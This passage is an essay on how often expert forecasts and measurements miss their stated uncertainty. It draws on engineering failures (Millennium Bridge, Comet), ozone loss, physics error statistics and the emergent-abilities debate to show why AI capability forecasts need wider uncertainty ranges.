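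The designers could also have learned about the danger from other bridges. Engineers reported in 1972 that a German footbridge had swayed under 300 to 400 people, and a 1975 film shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge, swaying under a crowd of demonstrators. A Paris footbridge had the same problem in 1999. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith say that such cases were not widely published, so practising engineers didn't know about them, and that none of the existing descriptions gave the size of the force. Their firm has an interest in this defence, but the lack of a figure for the force does seem to have been a real obstacle.

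Arup's engineers explained the Millennium Bridge's swaying by synchronisation. When the deck moves by chance, walking in time with it is more comfortable, so people fall into step, push together and increase the movement. This became a popular textbook example of how order arises among independent individuals. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that the swaying comes first and causes any falling into step. In their account, people walking out of step still adjust their balance when the deck moves, and on average these adjustments feed energy into the swaying.

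They support this with a formula for σ, the average damping that one walker adds, which is usually negative. The critical number of walkers is then −c₀/σ. This is the same threshold as Arup's, with the walkers' effect broken down into three parts. In their simulations, the largest part doesn't require people to change the timing of their steps. Negative damping set off the swaying in all three models of walking they tried, including one in which people synchronise easily.

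Evidence from other bridges also favours the balance explanation. At least 30 have swayed in this way, and the most definitive study of footsteps found only about 20% of the crowd in time with the deck. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd excited two sideways movements at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. Many of the other bridges showed "no evidence" of synchronisation, but that may be only because nobody filmed the walkers' feet. But in Arup's own tests, the engineers were surprised to find no lower limit to the frequencies that walkers could excite, which is odd if people have to match the bridge's rhythm. The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested the balance explanation in a letter four days after the opening, comparing the walkers to people who stand up together in a small boat.

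The revision made little difference to the repair, because Arup had based the repair on the measured force. The engineers planned for two people per square metre, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 at the opening-day peak. At that density, the slowest movement needed damping of over 20% of critical, about twenty times what the bridge had. They fitted 37 viscous dampers, which work like car shock absorbers, along with devices to reduce vertical movement. The bridge reopened in 2002.

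### Ozone loss over Antarctica

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the early 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified them as a growing source of chlorine in the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the world's ozone. Chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. A 1982 assessment by the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the world would lose 5–9% of its ozone in 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014, *The Antarctic ozone hole*).

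Three years later, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that October ozone over a British station in Antarctica had already dropped by about 30%. By 1987 the spring loss exceeded 50%, and it had reached 95% at heights between 15 and 20 kilometres.

The 1982 figure was a global average a century ahead, while the 1985 figure was for one place in one season, so dividing 30 by 5 or 9 would not give the forecast error. But scientists had no better forecast for Antarctica itself. According to *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, no photochemical model had predicted a loss of this size. Researchers had expected the main damage at about 40 kilometres, but it occurred at half that height or less, where no study had predicted that extra chlorine would do much.

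Solomon (1999) reports that reactions between gases have removed about 10% of the ozone at an altitude of 40 kilometres, as the chemists predicted. Their theory was correct, but they wrongly assumed that the reactions it covered were the only ones that mattered everywhere else.

Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that don't attack ozone. As long as it stays there it is harmless. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the pole and keep out warmer air, and the temperature inside falls below −80 °C. Thin clouds form, even though the air is extremely dry. On the surfaces of the cloud particles the two compounds react with each other and release chlorine gas, Cl₂. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits this gas into single chlorine atoms, which then destroy ozone in a cycle:

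Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and starts again. The models were missing these reactions as well as the cloud surfaces. The cycle that chemists had considered most important needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce under the weak spring sun. The chlorine reactions and the cloud surfaces together remove 1–2% of the ozone a day from late August. By early October, almost none remains between about 16 and 20 kilometres up.

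Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three scientists who reported the ozone loss, came across it while preparing for an open day in 1983. According to Science in School (2014), he drew a graph to reassure visitors that ozone was much the same as it had been 20 years before. The overall level was, but he noticed that the spring values seemed to be falling from year to year. Averaging over all seasons had concealed a large change in spring.

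Farman and colleagues suspected CFCs, but it was hard to see how gases released mostly in the north could do so much damage over the South Pole. In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986), Susan Solomon and colleagues used balloon measurements to show that most of the loss occurred at heights of 10 to 20 kilometres between August and October. They argued that gas reactions alone could not explain it, and proposed the reaction on cloud surfaces as the explanation. Other scientists thought a change in air movement might be responsible. A large field campaign then settled the question, and *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* says its results left "no doubt" that CFCs were the main cause.

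The chemists could probably have tested for this earlier. Explorers had described the polar clouds around the start of the twentieth century, and a laboratory could have combined the two chlorine compounds on ice if anyone had suspected that such thin clouds mattered. No one could have given the ozone layer spare capacity, as DuPont did with its reactor, so early warning depended on people who kept taking the same measurement year after year. In 1987, while scientists were still debating the cause of the hole, governments agreed to limit CFC production under the Montreal Protocol.

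### The Comet's fatigue test

The de Havilland Comet entered service on 2 May 1952 as the world's first jet airliner. It flew at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the difference in pressure between the cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. Every flight stretched the cabin slightly and then let it relax. Metal stretched this way often enough develops cracks, a process called fatigue.

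De Havilland expected a Comet cabin to last about 10,000 flights. The company had tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure, when the requirement was one and a third times, because its engineers believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical standards for British airliners, agreed. In 1953, as official concern about cabin fatigue grew, the company took the front section from those tests and pressurised it thousands more times. It failed at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles in all, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The result looked reassuring because the oldest Comets had made only about 800 flights by then.

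On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its fleet while a committee looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, and de Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another, with only 900 flights, crashed near Naples and killed 21 people.

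Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put an entire Comet cabin in a tank of water. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure of successive flights, and flexed the wings to imitate gusts. The cabin burst after 3,060 real and simulated flights. The investigators used strain gauges near the windows to estimate a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the metal. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but as an average over two or three inches. Wreckage from Elba showed fatigue at the corner of an aerial window in the roof.

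The company's own pressure test explains much of why the earlier result was so different. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the window corners, where fatigue would start, stretched permanently, while the metal around it sprang back. When engineers later applied the normal pressure, these corners carried less stress than those of a new cabin, so they resisted fatigue longer. The Court called this a "partial explanation". It also noted that the test section was incomplete, with a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, and that cabins built to the same drawings can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account for engineers, attributes the long test life "in large part" to the overload.

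*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports a later experiment that helps separate the causes. It tested another retired Comet with pressure alone, without flexing its wings. The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles and was close to bursting the cabin at 6,042.

| Cabin | Tested to twice working pressure? | Repeated load | Flights or cycles at failure |
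|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | Yes | Pressure only | about 18,000 |
| Retired Comet, later test | No | Pressure only, after 747 flights | 6,042 (failure imminent) |
| Comet in the 1954 tank test | No | Pressure and wing loads, after 1,230 flights | 3,060 |
| Elba aircraft | No | Real flights | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft (cause unproven) | No | Real flights | 900 |

On these figures, the overload and the incomplete section together lengthened the cabin's life by a factor of about three, and leaving out the wing loads doubled it again. The cabin in the tank test lasted more than twice as long as the Elba aircraft, which met vibration and landing loads that the tank didn't reproduce. However, each row is a single cabin, and with a natural spread of nine to one, chance could explain any of these differences. Mr Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, found it hard to believe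 that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was typical, though he could suggest no other cause.

The spread between cabins was a reason to distrust the 1953 result, because if the company's specimen had been the strongest in a nine-to-one range, the weakest would have lasted only 2,000 flights. De Havilland's chief structural engineer also knew that the earlier overload might have prolonged the section's life. He judged that 18,000 cycles left enough margin for that, and the Court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. Overloading was another cause that was considered but given too little weight.

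In 1953, de Havilland could have run a fatigue test on a cabin that had never been overloaded. It would have needed another test section, and without the wing loads the result would probably still have been too optimistic, but a failure after a few thousand cycles would have been hard to ignore. The company had gone well beyond the strength requirements, but the extra pressure that made it confident in the cabin also made its fatigue results unreliable. In 1956 the British authorities changed the rules to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

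## How often results fall outside the stated uncertainty

Finding out how common misses like those of Castle Bravo and the Comet are requires collecting every measurement or forecast of some kind, including those that turned out fine, and counting the misses. Physics is a good place to start because physicists have published their uncertainties for decades and have often later remeasured the same quantities with much better equipment.

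A physicist reports a result as, say, 10 ± 1, where the 1 is the standard error. If errors follow the normal curve (the familiar bell shape), the true value lies within one standard error of the result about 68% of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. Dividing the miss by the stated standard error makes results in different units comparable:

x = (true value − stated value) / standard error

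In 1961, the recommended value for the mass of the electron was 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV/c². The 1990 value was 0.510999, so the old one was off by 3.3 standard errors. If errors were normally distributed, one at least that large would occur about once in a thousand measurements.

### Measurements

In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared 340 pairs of old and new measurements in particle and nuclear physics. Each new measurement was at least four times as precise as the old one, so he could treat it as the true value. The old values missed by more than two standard errors 15 to 30% of the time, whereas a normal distribution predicts 5%. They missed by more than four standard errors about 5% of the time, some 700 times as often as predicted. He found a similar pattern in about 200 pairs of measurements of uranium in the soil around a former factory in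 Ohio. A laboratory had repeated the original measurements because lawyers wanted to know whether they were credible.

A simple exponential curve fits such data better. It gives the probability of a miss larger than x standard errors as e^(−x), so for three standard errors the comparison is:

- normal curve: 0.27%, or 1 in 370
- exponential curve: e^(−3) ≈ 5%, or 1 in 20

Bukhvostov (1997), in *On the probability distribution of the experimental results*, tested the normal and exponential distributions against 933 measurements of particle properties. Of these, 65 missed by more than three standard errors, while the normal distribution predicts two or three such misses and the exponential predicts 46. Bukhvostov also showed that doubling or tripling every error bar doesn't solve the problem, because bars wide enough to cover the extreme misses make moderate misses look far more likely than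 they are.

The largest count is by Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, who collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements. Bailey didn't need to know the true values, because he compared the measurements with each other. For every pair, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

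z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one team reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the difference is 20, the combined uncertainty is 5, and z, their ratio, is 4. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than one, three and five combined standard errors, and the width of the range needed to cover 95% of the differences.

| | z > 1 | z > 3 | z > 5 | 95% range (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
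| Medicine | 47% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 41% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 42% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |
| *Normal curve* | 32% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| *Exponential curve* | 37% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 3.0 |

Except in the laboratory comparisons, the first column is fairly close to the normal curve. Scientists are fairly good at judging the typical size of their errors but very bad at judging how often an error will be much larger than that.

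Even the exponential curve underestimates how often large misses occur. Bailey points out that the earlier studies favouring it all left out some measurements. Shlyakhter, for instance, dropped every miss of more than ten standard errors as a presumed blunder. With the extreme cases included, the probability of a miss falls much more slowly as the miss gets bigger. In nuclear physics, disagreements of more than ten standard errors were about a quarter as common as those of more than five, whereas under the exponential curve they would be about 1/150 as common.

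### What causes the large misses

Most of Bailey's data sets look no better when he uses only results from after 2000, so old, careless work is not the main cause. He also rules out selective publication, because journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false five-standard-error result that chance alone produced.

When somebody found the cause, it was sometimes a neglected mechanism. Current leaking from the local electric railway flowed along the vacuum pipe of LEP, a particle accelerator near Geneva, and changed its magnetic field, but during LEP's first five years nobody considered that trains might affect its measurements. In other cases the cause was a wrong assumption or a slip. A German team's 1996 value for the strength of gravity was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace this to a plausible but mistaken assumption about one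 component. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 when the true figure was about 31. American scientists never found the error in one measurement of Planck's constant, even after a new team checked every part of the apparatus.

These counts show how often stated uncertainties are too small. But nobody could work out from Bailey's data how often an omitted cause is the reason, because most scientists never publish why a result was bad, and many never find out.

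Bailey explains the pattern by how researchers check for hidden errors. They change the instrument, the time or the method and see whether the result changes. This will usually reveal a large error, but the checks share people, equipment and theory, so fewer of them are independent than it seems. In his model, only a few truly independent checks would produce the observed pattern.

The best results in Bailey's study came from six leading national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass. These laboratories share methods and compare results regularly, yet he estimates that even work of this quality misses by more than five standard errors about 0.1% of the time, over a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. The same laboratories did much worse at chemical analyses, such as measuring the amount of mercury in salmon. An institution's good record on one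 kind of measurement is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on another. Bailey also expects measurements at the frontier to go wrong more often, because every gain in precision makes some previously negligible effect important. This is a reason for caution when an AI developer that has predicted loss well offers to predict capabilities.

### Forecasts of population and energy

Forecasts fall outside their stated uncertainty more often than measurements do. The United Nations' 1973 projections of each country's population in 1985 had low, medium and high versions, and Shlyakhter treated the span from low to high as a 68% range. He did the same with government forecasters' 1983, 1985 and 1987 projections of American energy production and use in 1990.

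He described all his data with one number, u. Suppose the true spread of errors is t times what the forecaster stated, and t varies from case to case. The larger u is, the more t varies, and u = 0 gives back the normal curve. For large misses, the probability of being off by more than x stated standard deviations is roughly

e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

The value of u was about 1 for measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections. Under the formula, the chance of missing by more than three standard deviations is about 10% when u is 1 and about 33% when u is 3, compared with about 0.27% under a normal curve.

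The record for population projections may be worse than that. Shlyakhter again excluded misses of more than ten standard deviations, and only 114 of 164 countries remained. If he dropped the other 50 for this reason alone, almost a third of the projections missed by more than ten standard deviations. The result also depends on what the forecasters meant by "low" and "high". Shlyakhter had to guess, and he assumed the range was meant to cover 68% of outcomes. If it was meant to cover more, the forecasters were even more overconfident than he calculated.

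The energy projections made in 1987 had smaller errors than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so actual values fell outside them about as often. Projections for whole sectors of the economy were no more reliable than those for their parts. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) covered more than 170 producing and consuming sectors. It found that triangular distributions do even worse than the normal curve, because they give no probability to extreme outcomes beyond a hard upper and lower limit.

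It is a little unfair to count all of these as failed forecasts. Sherwin et al. (2018) note that the official US energy outlook projects what will happen if policies stay the same and no major technological breakthrough occurs, and is not meant to predict the future. The outlook deliberately and openly leaves out two important mechanisms. Problems arise when readers treat the projection as a forecast.

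Cost forecasts for energy technologies are a closer comparison to AI because they concern technical progress. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, researchers compared forecasts from experts and simple statistical models with actual costs in 2019. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers warn against generalising from these results because the technologies are related and the period was at most ten years. If one change made several technologies cheaper at once, the five misses would be closer to one or two independent misses.

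### Allowing for a flawed argument

A record of past misses can help a forecaster decide how far to widen a range. It is less help with a yes-or-no event, such as whether a new model will cross a danger threshold. For this, Ord and colleagues offer a formula. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument behind the forecast is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A). In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

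Suppose a forecast gives a 1% chance that an AI model will cross a danger threshold. Suppose also that the argument behind the forecast has a 20% chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of crossing is 15%.

P(X) = 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.008 + 0.030 = 0.038

The total is 3.8%, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the forecasters cut their 1% to 0.5%, the total would fall only to 3.4%. If an outside check of the argument halved the chance of a flaw, the total would fall to 2.4%.

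The 15% is the weak point, because it is hard to say what happens if an argument is wrong in some unknown way. Replacing it with 5% would make the total 1.8%, and replacing it with 40% would make it 8.8%. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate. The formula is still useful, because a forecaster who reports 1% is in effect claiming that the second term is close to zero, and should have to defend that claim.

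The chance of a flaw is easier to estimate in parts, using Ord and colleagues' split into theory, model and calculation:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the general background theory is good enough for the purpose, M that the model of the particular case is good enough, and C that the calculation is correct. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Ord and colleagues' example of a theory failure is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which left out heat from radioactivity, then unknown. Leaving it out today would be a modelling mistake, so the line between theory failures and modelling mistakes depends on what people know at the time. In a forecast of an AI model's abilities, the theory might be that loss falls smoothly with compute, the model would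 include the choice of which training stages to count, and the calculation would be the curve fit. Leaving out reinforcement learning would be a modelling mistake.

The historical error rates that Ord and colleagues collected are not reassuring. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. The chance of error also grows with the length of an argument. One analysis of whether an American particle collider could destroy the Earth put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, but the analysis took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers noticed a gap in the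 safety case. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody could have observed a universe in which the Earth had already been destroyed.

Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in an argument could generally just as easily mean the true risk is lower as higher, but when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Their formula therefore raises very small estimates and lowers very large ones, and has no clear effect on a forecast of 50%. They also recommend adding a second, independent argument so that the risk estimate depends less on either one.

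### Are the famous failures a biased sample?

Ord, in *The Precipice*, and Yudkowsky, in an essay on AI, cite a few well-known failed predictions to show that experts can be badly wrong about new technology. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", but he was running one within four years. Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had thought human flight was 50 years away.

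Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, argues that people who look for failed forecasts would be almost as likely to find these cases if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time, so the cases tell us very little about how often experts are right. He also questions the cases themselves. Fermi said that by "remote possibility" he meant ten per cent, and things with a ten per cent chance sometimes happen. The only evidence for Wright's prediction is his own recollection seven years later.

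In a comment on the piece, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that hand-picked cases are informative if the set they come from is small. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and two of them surprised almost everyone, the chance that the next one will do so is at least about 2%. Another commenter said that you learn the most from the first few observations when you start out knowing almost nothing. Aird replied that he was less worried about the number of cases than about how people had chosen them. A third commenter pointed out that you can find an excuse for nearly any failed prediction (it was badly worded, or secret, or not meant seriously), and doubted that the average expert prediction of the twentieth century was any better.

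Aird is right about frequency. Kokotajlo's argument gives a useful minimum for how often a technology surprises the world, but it doesn't show how often a forecast with a stated range fails. The point about excuses is also good, and the way to deal with it is to decide which predictions count before looking at how they turned out.

The same objection applies to Hanford, the Millennium Bridge, the ozone hole and the Comet, but much less to Shlyakhter and Bailey, who included every case that met a fixed rule. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* similarly scores all the breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* predicted between 2001 and 2005. Only four had reached sales of more than $10 billion, compared with eight technologies that the magazine hadn't picked. But the list gave no probabilities, so it can't show whether the magazine was overconfident.

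### Which error rates apply to AI

An AI forecaster who borrows an error rate from another field must choose which field, and the choice can greatly widen the forecast's range. In another invented example, a developer predicts a benchmark score of 65%, with a 68% chance of a result between 60 and 70. A normal curve gives a 95% range of 55 to 75. Shlyakhter's figure for physical measurements widens that range to 46 to 84. His figure for population and energy gives a range from about 25 to the maximum score, which makes the forecast almost worthless.

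Astronomers have had this problem with the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. Two ways of measuring it disagree by about five standard errors. López-Corredoira (2022), in *Hubble tensions*, studied 163 measurements from 1976 to 2019 and found that at least 15–20% had error bars that were too small. By that record, a gap of five standard errors is only as surprising as a gap of 2.25 would be under a normal curve, or about a 1 in 40 chance. *The Hubble Tension Survey* (2023) used 216 measurements from 2012 to 2022 and found it equivalent to a gap of 3, or about 1 in 370. There is a good argument for using the older record, because the newer one contains the disagreement being judged. If the gap has a real physical cause, it will make the error bars on both sides look too small.

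Physics is probably the wrong field from which to borrow a correction for AI forecasts, because the mass of the electron stays the same while physicists improve their instruments, whereas AI developers change their methods between the forecast and the finished model. Energy and population forecasts are more similar, since policies and technology can change after the forecast. But benchmark scores can't go above 100%, which limits how far some AI forecasts can miss, though not forecasts of the date when a model will reach a given score. At most, forecasters can safely carry over the finding that extreme misses are much more common than a normal curve implies. They have to estimate the size of the correction from the record of AI forecasts.

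Since few old AI forecasts came with a range, one way to build that record is hindcasting, in which researchers pretend to be in the past, forecast from the data available then, and score the result. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of many technologies. They assumed that each technology improves at its own steady average rate, with random shocks from year to year. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has m years of past changes to learn from, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is about

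K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from misjudging the average rate. With five years of data, the two are equal for a forecast five years ahead, and beyond that the second is larger. Dividing each error by the technology's own K puts errors from volatile and steady technologies on the same scale, so researchers can pool them.

Hindcasts can overstate how accurate forecasts would have been. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, assumed that the forecaster knew future production, because they wanted to test only the link between production and cost. An AI hindcast that treated the final training compute and post-training method as known would similarly leave out much of what makes forecasting before training hard.

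A proper reference class for AI would consist of forecasts made before training, each with a range, a probability and a list of assumptions. It would include unremarkable successes, forecasts that developers never published, and extreme misses of the kind Shlyakhter excluded. A laboratory's accuracy in measuring the kilogram is little evidence of its accuracy in testing salmon, and forecasts of loss and forecasts of benchmark scores would need separate records for the same reason.

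The record would also need to cover many separate training runs. A single new training method can raise a model's scores on dozens of benchmarks at once, and a forecaster who didn't expect the method will then miss on all of them. Counting that one mistake as dozens would make the record look much larger than it is.

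## Emergent abilities: scoring effects and controlled training experiments

Forecasters usually predict a larger model's score by extending the trend from smaller models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), at Google and elsewhere, collected dozens of cases in which this would have failed. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against training compute, scores for such an ability stay near the guessing rate, then climb steeply.

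Many of their examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks from many contributors. One of these tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Models began to unscramble words and answer questions in Persian at around the same sizes. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the BIG-bench project had proposed two measures for sorting its tasks. "Linearity" measures how steadily a score rises with scale, and "breakthroughness" measures how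 suddenly it rises.

Results on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, show how easily people can misread performance that stays flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the test. GPT-3's developers thought the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google later beat chance with PaLM, which was the same kind of model as GPT-3 but three times as large, so the test did not require a different architecture or objective.

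The model size at which an ability appears also depends on the method. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers. Training LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right with probability p, its expected score is p¹⁰.

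| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right, out of 10 | Share of tasks completely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

If a task requires ten correct steps and mistakes are independent, raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the score from 0.11 to 0.90. A similar improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 raises the score by only three percentage points, which looks like no progress on a graph. If each step is one token, per-step accuracy is e^(−L), where L is the loss on that token. A scaling law under which loss falls smoothly can therefore produce an apparent jump in the score, and the jump gets sharper as the answer gets longer. Mistakes are not actually independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation gives curves much like the published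 ones.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 completes about one task in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a benchmark with 100 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote extra test questions for two arithmetic tasks and found that every GPT-3 model they tried, down to 350 million parameters, scored above chance. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the models improved smoothly with size.

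Three-digit addition is one of the best-known examples of a sudden jump in ability. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If a model has to get three digits right, these scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. By this estimate, per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models and about 13 between the last two, so it improves slightly more slowly over the range where the overall score jumps. These figures are rough because some answers have four digits and carrying links one digit to the next.

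Schaeffer and colleagues then found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand in BIG-bench. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Under the second rule, a model gets no credit for raising its probability for the correct option from 5% to 24% on a four-option question. The 92% would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of BIG-bench tasks that use these rules, since rules that score most tasks will probably also account for most jumps.

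For more direct evidence, they rescored tasks on which the LaMDA models had shown jumps, using the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from the right answer. The jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created jumps in image networks that had never shown any. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures improve smoothly with size, but they seem to acquire the ability suddenly if a picture counts as a success only when its error is below a chosen cutoff.

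Some jumps may also be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families in BIG-bench. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though the product is closer to 90,000. Anyone who searches even 90,000 curves for sudden rises should expect to find a few by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some claimed emergent abilities look like mirages, but say that their paper does not rule out real ones in language models.

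### Why the jumps can still matter

Wei, the 2022 paper's first author, defends the strict scoring rules in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and argues that although 37 is closer than −2.591, partial credit for it would be arbitrary and not much use. The same is true of longer tasks. A user who wants a working program gets little from one in which nine of ten functions are correct, so a forecast often needs to predict the share of tasks completely right.

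A forecaster can use the formula for the ten-step task only if they know what the steps are. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. A coach can measure the height, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved the task. The London Millennium Bridge was an easier problem in this respect, because engineers could have measured its falling damping before the crowd reached the critical number.

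Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be valuable if it could be used to predict the strict score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. A smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show whether small training runs can predict that score, which has to be tested. According to Wei, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but there were other abilities that nobody could predict even from models with half the compute.

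Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In BIG-bench's task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, Wei found a large kink in the loss itself, and scores under several partial-credit rules rose sharply at the same model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth measures can improve when the ability does not. On a four-option test whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is twice as good, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. The paper finds that abilities appear once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains under continuous measures.

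The disagreement is partly about what "emergent" means. Schaeffer and colleagues take it to mean sharp and unpredictable. According to the review *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the loss paper proposes redefining emergent abilities as those that models with lower pretraining loss have and models with higher loss lack. The review also describes a view on which most of these abilities are just a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. Krakauer and colleagues think that most of this has little to do with emergence as other sciences use the term. For them, a system has an emergent property when its parts reorganise so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for billions of molecules. The change doesn't have to be sudden or surprising. A textbook-style survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*,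 still describes the suddenness as contested.

For forecasting, unpredictability matters more than suddenness, because a rise in ability is a surprise only if nobody predicted it, whether it is sharp or slow. The loss-based definition would help most if loss reliably predicted abilities, but *Capability Salience Vector* found models with equal loss and different MMLU scores, so any loss threshold is approximate.

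### Grokking: a delayed jump with a known cause

The scoring dispute is hard to settle from a model's outputs alone. In very small networks, researchers can examine the trained model's internals and see what changed when the score rose.

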